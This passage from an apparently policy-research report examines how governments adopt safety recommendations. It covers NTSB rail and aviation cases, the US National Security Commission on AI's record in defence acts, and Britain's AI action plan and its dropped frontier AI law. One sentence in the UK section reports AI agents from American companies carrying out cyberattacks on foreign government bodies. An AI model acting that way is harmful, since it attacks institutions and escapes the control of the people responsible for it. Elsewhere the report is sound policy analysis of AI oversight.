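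More seriously, the rate leaves out open recommendations. In 2025 the board closed five recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail safety regulator, and judged the response to all five acceptable. That gave the FRA a rate of 100% for the year, yet 38 other recommendations remained open with responses that the board considered unacceptable. The transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 such recommendations in total. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's analysis, which found that the FRA had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

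A recommendation can also count as a success after a very long wait. In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. METRO Magazine reports that the board's investigation led to its first recommendation on what the industry now calls positive train control, a system that brakes automatically if a train is about to hit another, pass a stop signal or go too fast. The board put the system on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990. It investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed almost 300 people, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019).

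Congress made the system compulsory in 2008, after a head-on collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. It set a deadline of 2015, then extended it twice (Omaha Daily Record, *Major Railroad Safety Technology Installed By Deadline*). Railways finished at the end of 2020, at a cost of roughly $15 billion (Railway Age, 2020). The NTSB then announced that it would close three recommendations, made after crashes in 1996, 2003 and 2005, as "acceptable action" (NTSB, 2021), so the statistics count them the same way as the lock ring recommendation.

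In the board's most recent large case, the government acted quickly on some recommendations and slowly on others. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. That March the board issued two urgent recommendations on keeping helicopters and airliners apart there, and the transport secretary acted at once. The board also wants aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby traffic. It had recommended this several times over two decades, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not required it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. A Senate bill would force the FAA to require the equipment. NTSB (2026) complained in February that a rival House bill would leave out this and many other recommendations, and the House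 committees revised their text. Congress still left for its August recess without a final bill, which Homendy (2026) protested in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*.

### Fast and slow adoption

| Measure | Who pays | How it became binding | Time from first recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases for British oil platforms | Operators, whose association had asked for something similar | Regulations | About 2 years |
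| Keeping helicopters and airliners apart near Washington | Mainly helicopter operators, who lost some access | Order by officials | Immediate |
| Evacuation plans for disabled residents | Building owners, residents and the state | Regulations | 6½ years, diluted |
| Automatic train braking | Railways, about $15 billion | Act of Congress | Nearly 40 years to the Act, about 50 to completion |
| Traffic warnings in aircraft | Aircraft owners | Not binding by July 2026 | About 20 years so far |

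Cost clearly matters, but industry objections may matter more. Offshore operators spent heavily and still supported Cullen's main proposals, while housing and fire specialists told the government that evacuation plans could not work. Five well-known cases are not enough to separate the two effects, especially since an industry is less likely to object to a cheap measure.

The measures that went to Congress waited longest, but this overstates how much the need for a statute delayed them. The board asked the FAA to require traffic warnings, and its supporters turned to Congress because the FAA had not done so, which means the need for a statute was partly a result of the regulator's reluctance. Ministers also refused for years to require evacuation plans, even though these needed only regulations.

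Having a regulator is not enough either, since American railways and airlines had one throughout. After Piper Alpha, the government gave responsibility for offshore safety to a regulator that had no role in oil production, was instructed to carry out the report's recommendations, and had inspectors to send offshore. The NTSB and the former oil spill commissioners could only publicise inaction. Publicity rarely seems to have been enough, but it kept proposals ready for when another crash or a new government gave them a chance of being adopted.

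These cases are only a partial guide to artificial intelligence, because every body described here was responding to deaths or abuse that had already happened. The NTSB could count the accidents that automatic braking would have prevented. Much AI safety advice concerns harm that has not yet happened, so the people giving it have no such count and no bereaved families to press their case. Adoption rates from disaster inquiries therefore probably overstate how often AI safety advice will be adopted. Australia, for example, did not revive AI rules it had dropped until after an AI incident. Early advice may have an advantage in cost, however, because a company can often build in a safeguard more cheaply than it can add one later. Automatic braking and evacuation plans were expensive partly because the railways and tower blocks already existed.

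## The United States National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, though no AI disaster had prompted it. In Tama's terms, the NSCAI was an agenda commission. Governments have ignored about half of the main proposals from such commissions. Yet Congress had already turned some of the NSCAI's advice into law by the time the commission published its final report in March 2021.

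The defence act for 2019 created the commission to find ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. NSCAI's *Preface* lists the topics the commission had to cover. Most concern investment, research, staff and competition with other countries, though the list also includes ethics and the risks of military use. This mandate probably explains why only three of the final report's 16 chapters deal mainly with preventing harm from America's own use of AI.

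### Members and methods

Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Department of Commerce one, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had also invested in a Pentagon contractor, chaired the commission. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which were competing for Pentagon contracts, each had a senior executive on it. The companies mostly avoided WIRED's question about whether this created conflicts of interest. A spokesperson for Schmidt said he had filed the required ethics paperwork and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed it.

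Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who had organised protests at Google against a Pentagon project, told WIRED that the commission was "extraordinarily conflicted". The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, replied that most members came from outside the technology industry and that the staff had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. Some of the measures that Congress adopted steer the Pentagon towards buying more from companies like the members' own, so they had well-placed supporters from the start, though the conflict doesn't make the advice wrong.

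NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published before its final report, included a funding table and draft legislation. The 756-page final report included bills and executive orders that politicians could copy. The commission then stayed open until October 2021 to promote its advice, and Bajraktari told Defense Daily that it would concentrate on getting proposals into the next defence act. MeriTalk reported that Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House subcommittee for military technology, had pushed for the commission's creation and were working to enact its recommendations. Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor led by Bajraktari.

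### The annual defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. A proposal that would never get its own vote can become law as one of the act's hundreds of sections, as 25 recommendations from a cybersecurity commission did. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through this act.

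The annual defence authorisation bill suits recommendations about the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, whose work it already covers, but is less promising for rules on private companies. It can set up a programme and may state how much Congress can spend on it, but the agency gets the money only if Congress passes a separate appropriation. The act for 2026, for example, authorises $150 million a year for two years to police American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, but the Treasury cannot spend that until Congress appropriates it. A funding recommendation should therefore count as enacted only when Congress has appropriated the money.

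### Nineteen recommendations, not 190 laws

Congress included 19 of the commission's recommendations in the defence act it approved in December 2020, according to a commission count reported by WIRED. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter article, credited WIRED with the finding that the recommendations were "enshrined in over 190 laws" in 2021, but that number does not appear in the WIRED article. The Batch also gives the figure of 19 later in its article, attributing it to the commission's former spokesperson. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October*, which covered the announcement of the commission's closure, reported the number as "over 19". The figure of 190 laws is most likely an error, made by adding a zero to 19 and changing recommendations to laws.

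The figure of 19 is the commission's own count for a single act, and it doesn't show whether the Pentagon carried out the measures. It also can't be used to calculate a success rate for the final report, because the 19 measures came from the earlier papers and Congress passed the act before the final report was published.

Congress ordered reports that look ideal for tracking how the Pentagon responded to the final report's advice. Section 247 of the defence act for 2022, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required the defence secretary to tell Congress every year for two years whether the department intended to implement each recommendation. The secretary had to provide a timeline and a plan for each recommendation the department intended to implement, and a justification for each one it did not. Yearly briefings had to state how much money each activity received.

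Section 247 required the kind of yearly progress reports on a commission's advice that GAO had wanted in the 1970s. But it did not require the Pentagon to publish them, and none appears to be public, so a researcher who wants to read one would probably have to file a freedom of information request. The section also let the department say, based on its own analysis, that it was already implementing a recommendation through other work. The reporting requirement ended in December 2023, before many slow measures could have been finished, and it never covered civilian research money.

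### Twelve recommendations

Without those reports, the outcomes have to come from statutes, budgets and later studies. The five-year limit for a verdict passed in March 2026.

| Recommendation | Purpose and instrument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Promotion, money | Diluted: about $3.3 billion in 2025 |
| A National Technology Foundation with $20 billion a year | Promotion, new body | Diluted: a directorate inside an existing agency |
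| 30 more AI research institutes | Promotion, money | Diluted: about ten more than already planned, by 2023 |
| Reviving advanced chip manufacturing | Promotion, money | In operation |
| A degree-granting digital service academy | Promotion, new body | Dropped |
| AI skills in military recruitment and personnel offices | Promotion, duty on the Pentagon | Enacted, operation unclear |
| Pentagon AI centre reporting to the deputy secretary | Promotion, duty on the Pentagon | Enacted, later undone |
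| Continuous testing of military AI | Safety, duty on the Pentagon | Partly enacted, first full assessments due by 2028 |
| National standards and tools for measuring AI reliability | Safety, voluntary guidance | In operation, in part |
| A full-time responsible-AI lead in each security agency | Safety, new posts | Diluted |
| Risk assessments and redress when security agencies use AI | Safety, duty on agencies | Diluted |
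| A public statement that only humans can authorise nuclear weapons | Restraint, voluntary guidance | Survives |

#### Research money

NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year, from about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. (That is five doublings in six years, which leaves one year without growth.) The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025, according to AIP, a physics organisation that follows science budgets. The two targets add up to the $40 billion that some news reports gave.

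On this schedule, non-defence spending should have reached $16 billion in fiscal year 2025. It was roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of the target, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. The Atlantic Council found that spending had stayed at around $3.3 billion for four years. On these figures, spending has more than tripled since 2020, though some of the increase may come from agencies labelling more of their work as AI.

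Congress had authorised a little over $6 billion over five years for AI work at four agencies through the National AI Initiative Act, part of the defence act for 2021. The commission's schedule for the same five years adds up to about $31 billion across the whole government. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorised large increases for science agencies in general, but it then appropriated far less. Senators took up the target again in 2024, recommending at least $32 billion a year in a bipartisan report. Later that year, a House task force supported AI research without naming a figure, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024).

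The CHIPS and Science Act funded chip factories but mostly only promised money for research. The commission had called for reviving advanced chip manufacturing in the United States, and the defence act for 2021 had authorised subsidies without funding them. In 2022 Congress appropriated about $52.7 billion for chip programmes, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives. Chip companies were few, stood to gain billions and lobbied hard during a shortage that had stopped car production lines. The benefits of university research are spread much more widely. Wilson's scheme would predict this result, which also shows that the label "money" covers both easy and hard recommendations. The commission deserves only a little of the credit for the subsidies.

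Some lawmakers may also have thought the research money unnecessary, since American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024. CSIS argues that private investment is no substitute, because companies concentrate on products and underinvest in early research that benefits everybody, such as interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. The commission's priorities for the money included testing methods, risk assessment and systems that withstand attack. The shortfall therefore probably held back safety research somewhat too, even though the $32 billion counts as a promotion measure.

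The commission wanted the National Technology Foundation to be an independent agency that would turn science into usable technology. Congress instead gave a legal basis to a new technology directorate, with a far smaller budget, within the National Science Foundation. The commission also asked for 30 more AI research institutes when the science foundation had funded or planned 15. By 2023, the science foundation had added ten, for a total of 25.

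#### Staff and new offices

The recommendations that cost little and concerned only the Pentagon were adopted fastest. The act for 2021 covered evaluating recruits' computational thinking and training personnel departments to find AI talent, according to The Batch. It also required the Pentagon to bring in technology workers through an existing exchange programme with industry. The section 247 reports should have recorded whether anyone has since tested recruits' computational thinking.

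The same act made the director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defence. This arrangement lasted about a year. In February 2022 a new chief digital and AI officer took over the centre and two other offices, as a lawmaker explained at a congressional hearing. The new officer also reported to the deputy secretary at first, but in August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under its research and engineering chief.

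The digital service academy was a more ambitious proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* describes a tuition-free university whose graduates would owe the government five years of work. It had not opened by March 2026. The cost of a new university and the lack of an existing agency that wanted it are likelier obstacles than organised opposition, since the academy was meant to promote AI and threatened no industry.

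#### Testing military AI

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* warned that the Pentagon's usual ways of testing equipment were inadequate for AI. An AI system can fail in conditions unlike its training data, and an update may change its behaviour, whereas a missile's guidance electronics stay much the same after testing. The commission wanted the Pentagon to test AI systems continuously, from the first design requirements to use in the field.

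The advice circulated for years among specialists. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the air force, quoted it at length. In February 2025 the Pentagon's testing office issued a guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (Department of Defense, 2025), which covers topics such as whether operators trust a system as much as its reliability warrants. A guidebook helps people who already want to test, but it does not stop anyone from fielding an untested system. A month later CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, was still calling for a framework across the armed forces. Congress required one that December, nearly five years after the commission's report.

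The commission also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to provide and regularly update standards, metrics and tools. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as the defence act for 2021 required. Like the commission's request, the framework is voluntary, but it mainly sets out a process for managing risk rather than the performance metrics the commission had in mind.

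#### Risk assessments and redress

The commission wanted Congress to require public risk reports and impact assessments from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. It also wanted outside centres to test systems that could affect Americans, and a way for people to challenge decisions that an AI system had influenced. WIRED reported in November 2021 that Congress was considering two of the safety proposals for the next defence act: formal assessments of risks to privacy and civil liberties, and full-time leaders on responsible AI.

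Congress took a less direct route in the later defence act for 2023, which required the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices when writing guidance for agencies. The guidance of March 2024 required impact assessments for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and a way to appeal where practicable. The version that replaced it in April 2025 kept both for "high-impact" uses. Neither version covers national security systems or the intelligence agencies, which were the commission's main subject. A separate framework of October 2024 called for risk assessments there too, but it is presidential policy, which a later president can change without Congress. The recommendation has therefore been diluted, and has done more for an airport passenger wrongly flagged by an ordinary screening system than for somebody on a secret watchlist.

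Oversight has weakened since the report. The commission had proposed giving the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, a role in overseeing AI. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

The proposal for responsible-AI leads also changed as it became policy. There are now chief AI officers across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but they usually have to speed up adoption as well as make it safe. By law, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads both its new model assessments and a task force meant to get more staff using AI. One person can do both jobs, but Cullen's inquiry ended a similar combination in the North Sea.

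### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

The commission recommended that the United States state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* specified that the statement should appear in the next Nuclear Posture Review. That review, published in October 2022, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, affirmed that humans should keep control over such decisions, but Russia has not joined them.

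The government adopted this restraint recommendation with its main requirement intact, but it was very easy to adopt. The commission was asking the government to confirm an existing policy, no company had to change anything, and the Pentagon could do it without Congress. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence that governments will accept restraint when they have to give something up.

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It argued that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if people design and test them properly and a human commander authorises their use, and that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this. It also saw practical obstacles to a treaty, which Just Security lists as the lack of an agreed definition, the difficulty of checking compliance and the risk that America's adversaries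 would cheat. In a draft report quoted by Information Age, the commission wrote that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones".

The last argument is in tension with the nuclear recommendation, where the commission accepted that nobody could verify a Russian or Chinese pledge but thought that one could still be stabilising. The two positions may be compatible, because no government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, while a country that secretly kept autonomous weapons after a ban might win battles with them. But then the objection to a ban is that a country could gain by cheating, and verification could in principle reduce that problem. The commission did recommend research on verifying future arms control agreements.

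The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's confidence with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defence, supports a narrower limit, with arms control for systems that could order a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike by themselves.

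The commission never recommended a ban on autonomous weapons, so a researcher cannot count one as safety advice that the government dropped. The same is true of limits on domestic uses of AI. In *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021), EPIC welcomed the proposed audits and assessments but objected that the commission had asked for a task force to recommend legal restrictions without proposing any for Congress to enact.

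### Testing and oversight in the defence act for 2026

Congress passed the defence act for 2026 in December 2025. It has nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up military use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, examine several that deal with testing and oversight:

| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | A common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | Framework by June 2027, major systems assessed by January 2028 |
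| 1535 | A committee of senior officials to prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| 1061 | Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons | Within 30 days of each waiver |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI systems, extending to contractors | Progress update by June 2026 |

Section 1533 comes closest to the commission's advice, since it covers testing procedures, performance standards and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section without mentioning the commission, and nearly five years of rapid AI progress had given Congress many new reasons to want testing. The commission probably influenced the section indirectly at most, having helped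 to keep the idea under discussion among the people who write testing policy.

The other oversight provisions look more independent of the commission. Basumallik and colleagues trace section 1061 to the defence acts for 2024 and 2025, through which Congress had sought more information about the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. The commission had considered the Pentagon's procedures adequate, so section 1061 arguably reflects less trust in the department. Section 1535 sets up a committee on artificial general intelligence, which the commission treated as one research topic among many. However, the new committee resembles the steering committee on emerging technology that the commission had proposed. Two of the three senior officials proposed as chairs of that committee, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, now lead the new one.

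It is unclear how much the new sections will achieve. The law required the Pentagon to establish the section 1535 committee by April 2026, but by the end of June no public document showed whether it had. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. But unlike section 247, the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the committee's report.

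Section 1533 sets no minimum standard for models. It requires assessments only of systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. For example, a targeting system used by 40 officers could go unassessed.

The officials who must carry out these sections also have orders to move quickly. Kraus reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using AI that does not fully behave as intended. The strategy also creates a board to remove whatever slows AI down. Kraus thinks the assessments may focus less on safety than the statute suggests. Section 1513 will eventually bind private contractors, but it requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the downsides of slowing development.

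The act does contain one outright AI ban. Section 1532 forbids the Pentagon to use systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and certain others linked to rival countries, with waivers for purposes such as research. The ban is intended partly for safety, since Congress feared spying and sabotage, and partly to compete with China. It mostly takes business from foreign companies, and their American competitors have no reason to object.

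## The United Kingdom's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, the British government asked one person, the technology investor Matt Clifford, for its AI strategy. It published his AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. Of the plan's 50 recommendations, 22 concern computing power, data and skilled people, and eight concern regulation, safety and assurance (independent checks that AI systems work as claimed). Another 19 are meant to get public services and businesses using AI, and the last would create a unit to back British AI companies.

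Clifford kept to his mandate, which was growth. He judged that investing and preparing too little was a much greater risk than doing too much, and he called Britain's light regulation a strength worth preserving. The plan contains some safety advice, but none of its 50 recommendations would forbid, limit or delay anything an AI developer does, so it cannot show how ministers respond to proposals for such restrictions.

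### The same-day response

The UK government answered all 50 recommendations on the day it published them. It marked 47 "Agree" and two "Partially agree", which were for a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI and easier visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. On the remaining recommendation, to reform copyright law, the government said only that it had launched a consultation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) read the response as a promise to take all 50 forward, with slight reservations about two.

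An outright acceptance rate of 94 per cent would be astonishing for a public inquiry. For a lone adviser working close to ministers it is much less so, since officials who can answer 50 recommendations on publication day have probably been discussing them for weeks. The answers are more informative than the labels, because several that begin with "Agree" go on to promise less than Clifford wanted:

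| Clifford's recommendation | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| Require all regulators to report yearly on how they have enabled AI innovation and growth | Departments will "request" reports from regulators with significant AI activities |
| Commit to funding regulators' AI skills | Departments will discuss future needs with their regulators before the spending review |
| Rapidly identify at least five valuable public datasets to open up | Officials will explore how to take this forward |
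| Back a long-term computing plan with a ten-year investment commitment | A ten-year "roadmap" |

This is reframing, as in the Australian inquiries. But these four recommendations are mostly measures to promote AI, so ministers were not reframing only safety recommendations. The clearest safety recommendation was to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and ministers promised more than Clifford had asked for, including a new law.

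### Thirty-eight out of fifty

A year later the UK government announced that it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions", or 76 per cent. It also launched a dashboard to track each action. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, data scientists in the prime minister's office built the dashboard, so this is another government assessing its own progress.

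The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded the total "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) likewise reported that only some of the regulatory tasks were complete. Lewis Silkin did not list the recommendations it counted. If it meant the eight in the plan's section on regulation, safety and assurance, the government met four of those (50 per cent) and 34 of the other 42 (81 per cent).

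With only eight recommendations in the group, even a gap that looks this large could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test checks whether chance alone could plausibly produce such a split. If the 50 recommendations were written on cards, 38 of them stamped "met", and eight cards were dealt from the shuffled pack, on average about two of the eight would have no stamp. In the real plan, the number was four. Of the roughly 537 million possible hands of eight cards, about 44 million contain four or more without a stamp, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

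This figure is above the 5 per cent threshold that researchers usually use for statistical significance, and a single official's decision about what to mark as complete could change it considerably. With the total held at 38, if the government had met five of the eight instead of four, the chance of a result at least that bad for the section would be 29 per cent. If it had met three, the chance would be 1.4 per cent.

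The 8 per cent figure probably also makes the gap look more surprising than it is. One of the plan's several sections was bound to do worst, and people singled this one out after seeing the scores. The test also treats the recommendations as independent, but the government gave identical responses to six of the data recommendations, and those six may well have succeeded or stalled together.

### The eight recommendations by purpose

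The bigger problem is that most of the section is not about safety. Lewis Silkin fairly called these recommendations "regulation", but anyone who takes that to mean "safety" will misunderstand the score. The table sorts the recommendations by purpose and splits the first one into its two parts.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Instrument | State in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support and expand AISI | Safety | Money | £240 million allocated |
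| Clarify how Britain will regulate the most advanced models | Safety | Binding duty, implied | No law |
| Make copyright rules on text and data mining as competitive as the EU's | Promotion | Binding duty, loosened | Reform not begun |
| Fund regulators' AI skills | Mixed | Money | Two funds, of £3.6 million and £8.9 million |
| Put safe AI innovation into departments' guidance to regulators | Promotion | Guidance | Guidance issued |
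| Speed up AI in priority sectors, with sandboxes | Promotion | Binding duty, loosened | Some regulators running their own, consultation on a national one |
| Make regulators report yearly on how they have enabled AI | Promotion | Disclosure | Reports still to come |
| Support AI assurance | Mixed | Money | £11 million fund, not yet open to applicants |
| Consider the role of the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research centre | Promotion | Existing body | Not mentioned in the progress update |

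Text and data mining means copying large amounts of material so that a computer can analyse it, which is how developers train AI models. Lewis Silkin lists the copyright reform and the sandboxes as unfinished, and CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) confirms from the dashboard that the copyright work had not begun. If four of the section's eight recommendations were unmet, these two make up half of them. Both are promotion measures, so the government can have met at most three of the five promotion recommendations, or 60 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the rest of the plan.

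The other three are the AISI recommendation and the two mixed ones. Since AISI got its money, the government presumably counted that recommendation as met, which puts the rate for the three between 33 and 100 per cent. That range is too wide to show whether ministers neglect safety. The comparison group of 42 other recommendations also includes one that is largely a safety measure, a proposal to reduce the security and environmental risks of data centres.

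AISI did well by most standards. It received the £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and by January 2026 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models. The government set aside far more to promote AI, with up to £500 million for the new unit backing British companies and £2 billion for computing power, though supercomputers cost more than researchers. Supporting AISI also meant expanding an existing institute and imposed no costs on companies.

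The remaining evidence hints that the policy instrument mattered. The safety measure that needed only money went ahead. The copyright reform stalled, even though it was meant to help AI companies and the government wanted to help them. It needs a change in the law, and its likely losers, who include publishers, musicians and other rights holders, are organised. In Wilson's terms, this is interest-group politics. The proposed national sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, would supervise products that existing regulation holds back, so it too probably needs new legal powers. Three cases are not much evidence, but they all fit the instrument explanation, while the purpose explanation would have predicted the reverse.

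### What counts as met

The government says it met its *commitments* on 38 actions. It made those commitments in its own response and, as with the regulators' yearly reports, they could be weaker than the recommendations. If a minister promised only to explore an idea, exploring it counts as meeting the commitment.

techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), a comment from the technology industry's trade body, gives a good idea of where the ticks were. It found particular progress on compute planning, the designation of sites for data centres, skills programmes and new institutions. Work on expanding pilots nationally, helping small firms adopt AI and settling regulatory uncertainty was still under way. Broadly, the government had finished the things it could announce.

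Clifford wanted AI Growth Zones, data centre sites with quicker planning approval and better access to power, so that companies could build faster. By January 2026 the government had designated five, and it listed moving them "from designation to delivery" among the jobs still to do. Designation is a real and probably necessary decision, but it does not by itself provide any computing capacity.

Public computing power shows how long a recommendation can take to carry out, even with a published plan and a budget. Clifford recommended expanding capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. According to a UK government infographic, it had risen from 2 to 21 exaflops in a year (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). That was 5 per cent of the infographic's 2030 target of 420 exaflops.

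Clifford also wanted the government to appoint "AI champions" in major industries to develop adoption plans. Eight were in post by January 2026, but the appointments alone did not complete the recommendation. Their plans first appeared that June, in the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026).

This generous scoring inflates the results for promotion at least as much as for safety. It may even have widened the gap between the regulation section and the rest, because the government can designate a zone with one announcement, while the sandbox was apparently still listed as "in progress" after its consultation had opened. Counting only measures in operation with their main requirement intact would give a total well below 38, and the other sections would probably lose more than the regulation section.

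There seems to be no newer official total, but some of the regulatory items have progressed. In May 2026 the rail regulator, ORR (2026), published an AI action plan in reply to a letter from the government. ORR promised guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that can handle AI products, sandboxes "where beneficial", and annual progress reports. This is close to what Clifford wanted from regulators, and it came without the legal requirement he had recommended.

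### The promised law on the most powerful models

The most important safety measure connected with the plan appeared in the UK government's response, not in the 50 recommendations. Clifford asked the government to say quickly how it would regulate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) and to protect AISI's good relations with developers when it did so, but he did not ask for a law. The government replied that it would consult on legislation to protect the country from the "critical risks" of the next generation of these models, and that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. The response listed this answer with a date of spring 2025.

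No such law followed. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in *Guardrails for growth* that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI could test models before release only because companies let it, and had no guarantee that they would continue to.

The figure of 38 out of 50 doesn't show this. Lewis Silkin wrote that AI legislation "wasn't in last year's commitments", which is true of the recommendations but overlooks the government's answer on AISI. If funding the institute was enough to earn a tick on the dashboard, the missing law didn't lower the government's score. Counting the two halves of Clifford's recommendation separately gives one success out of two instead of one out of one, because the funded half is in operation and the regulatory half is not.

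Lewis Silkin blames the delay on a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulating AI discourages other governments from doing so. That is plausible for 2025, but by autumn 2026 there was more pressure to act. AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies abroad, and Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety. Yet *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

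Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. Clifford had recommended loosening that law to promote AI. The recommendation had stalled, and a minister was now presenting the result as a safeguard. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. The safeguard is weak because, as Breese explains, a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners but is not forbidden to train. British copyright law also does not stop anyone from training a model in California.

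The government did take a narrower route. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. He announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. Within days ministers proposed a new clause to that bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers were adding AI powers to a bill already going through Parliament, much as Congress does with the annual defence act. However, a power that ministers may use is weaker than a duty on every developer to have its models tested before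 release.

The Commons committee wanted independent testing before release to be a legal duty. It identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a new frontier AI law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed the testing duty. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

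Reynolds mainly argued that companies might respond to a law by withholding their best models from Britain. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Clifford had worried about AISI's relations with developers too, but he wanted regulation to protect them, whereas officials now treated them as a reason not to regulate. The fear has some basis, since Britain is a medium-sized market and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. But developers already let AISI test their models, so testing itself wouldn't drive them away. They would be more likely to object to a regulator that could publish bad results or block a release. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. No British government has tried this, so it is unknown whether a large developer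 would give up its British customers to avoid those terms.

As of early December 2026, the promised law counts as dropped and the clause in the cyber security bill counts as undecided. If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it, they will have revived part of the promise in a weaker form.

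## California's working group on frontier AI models

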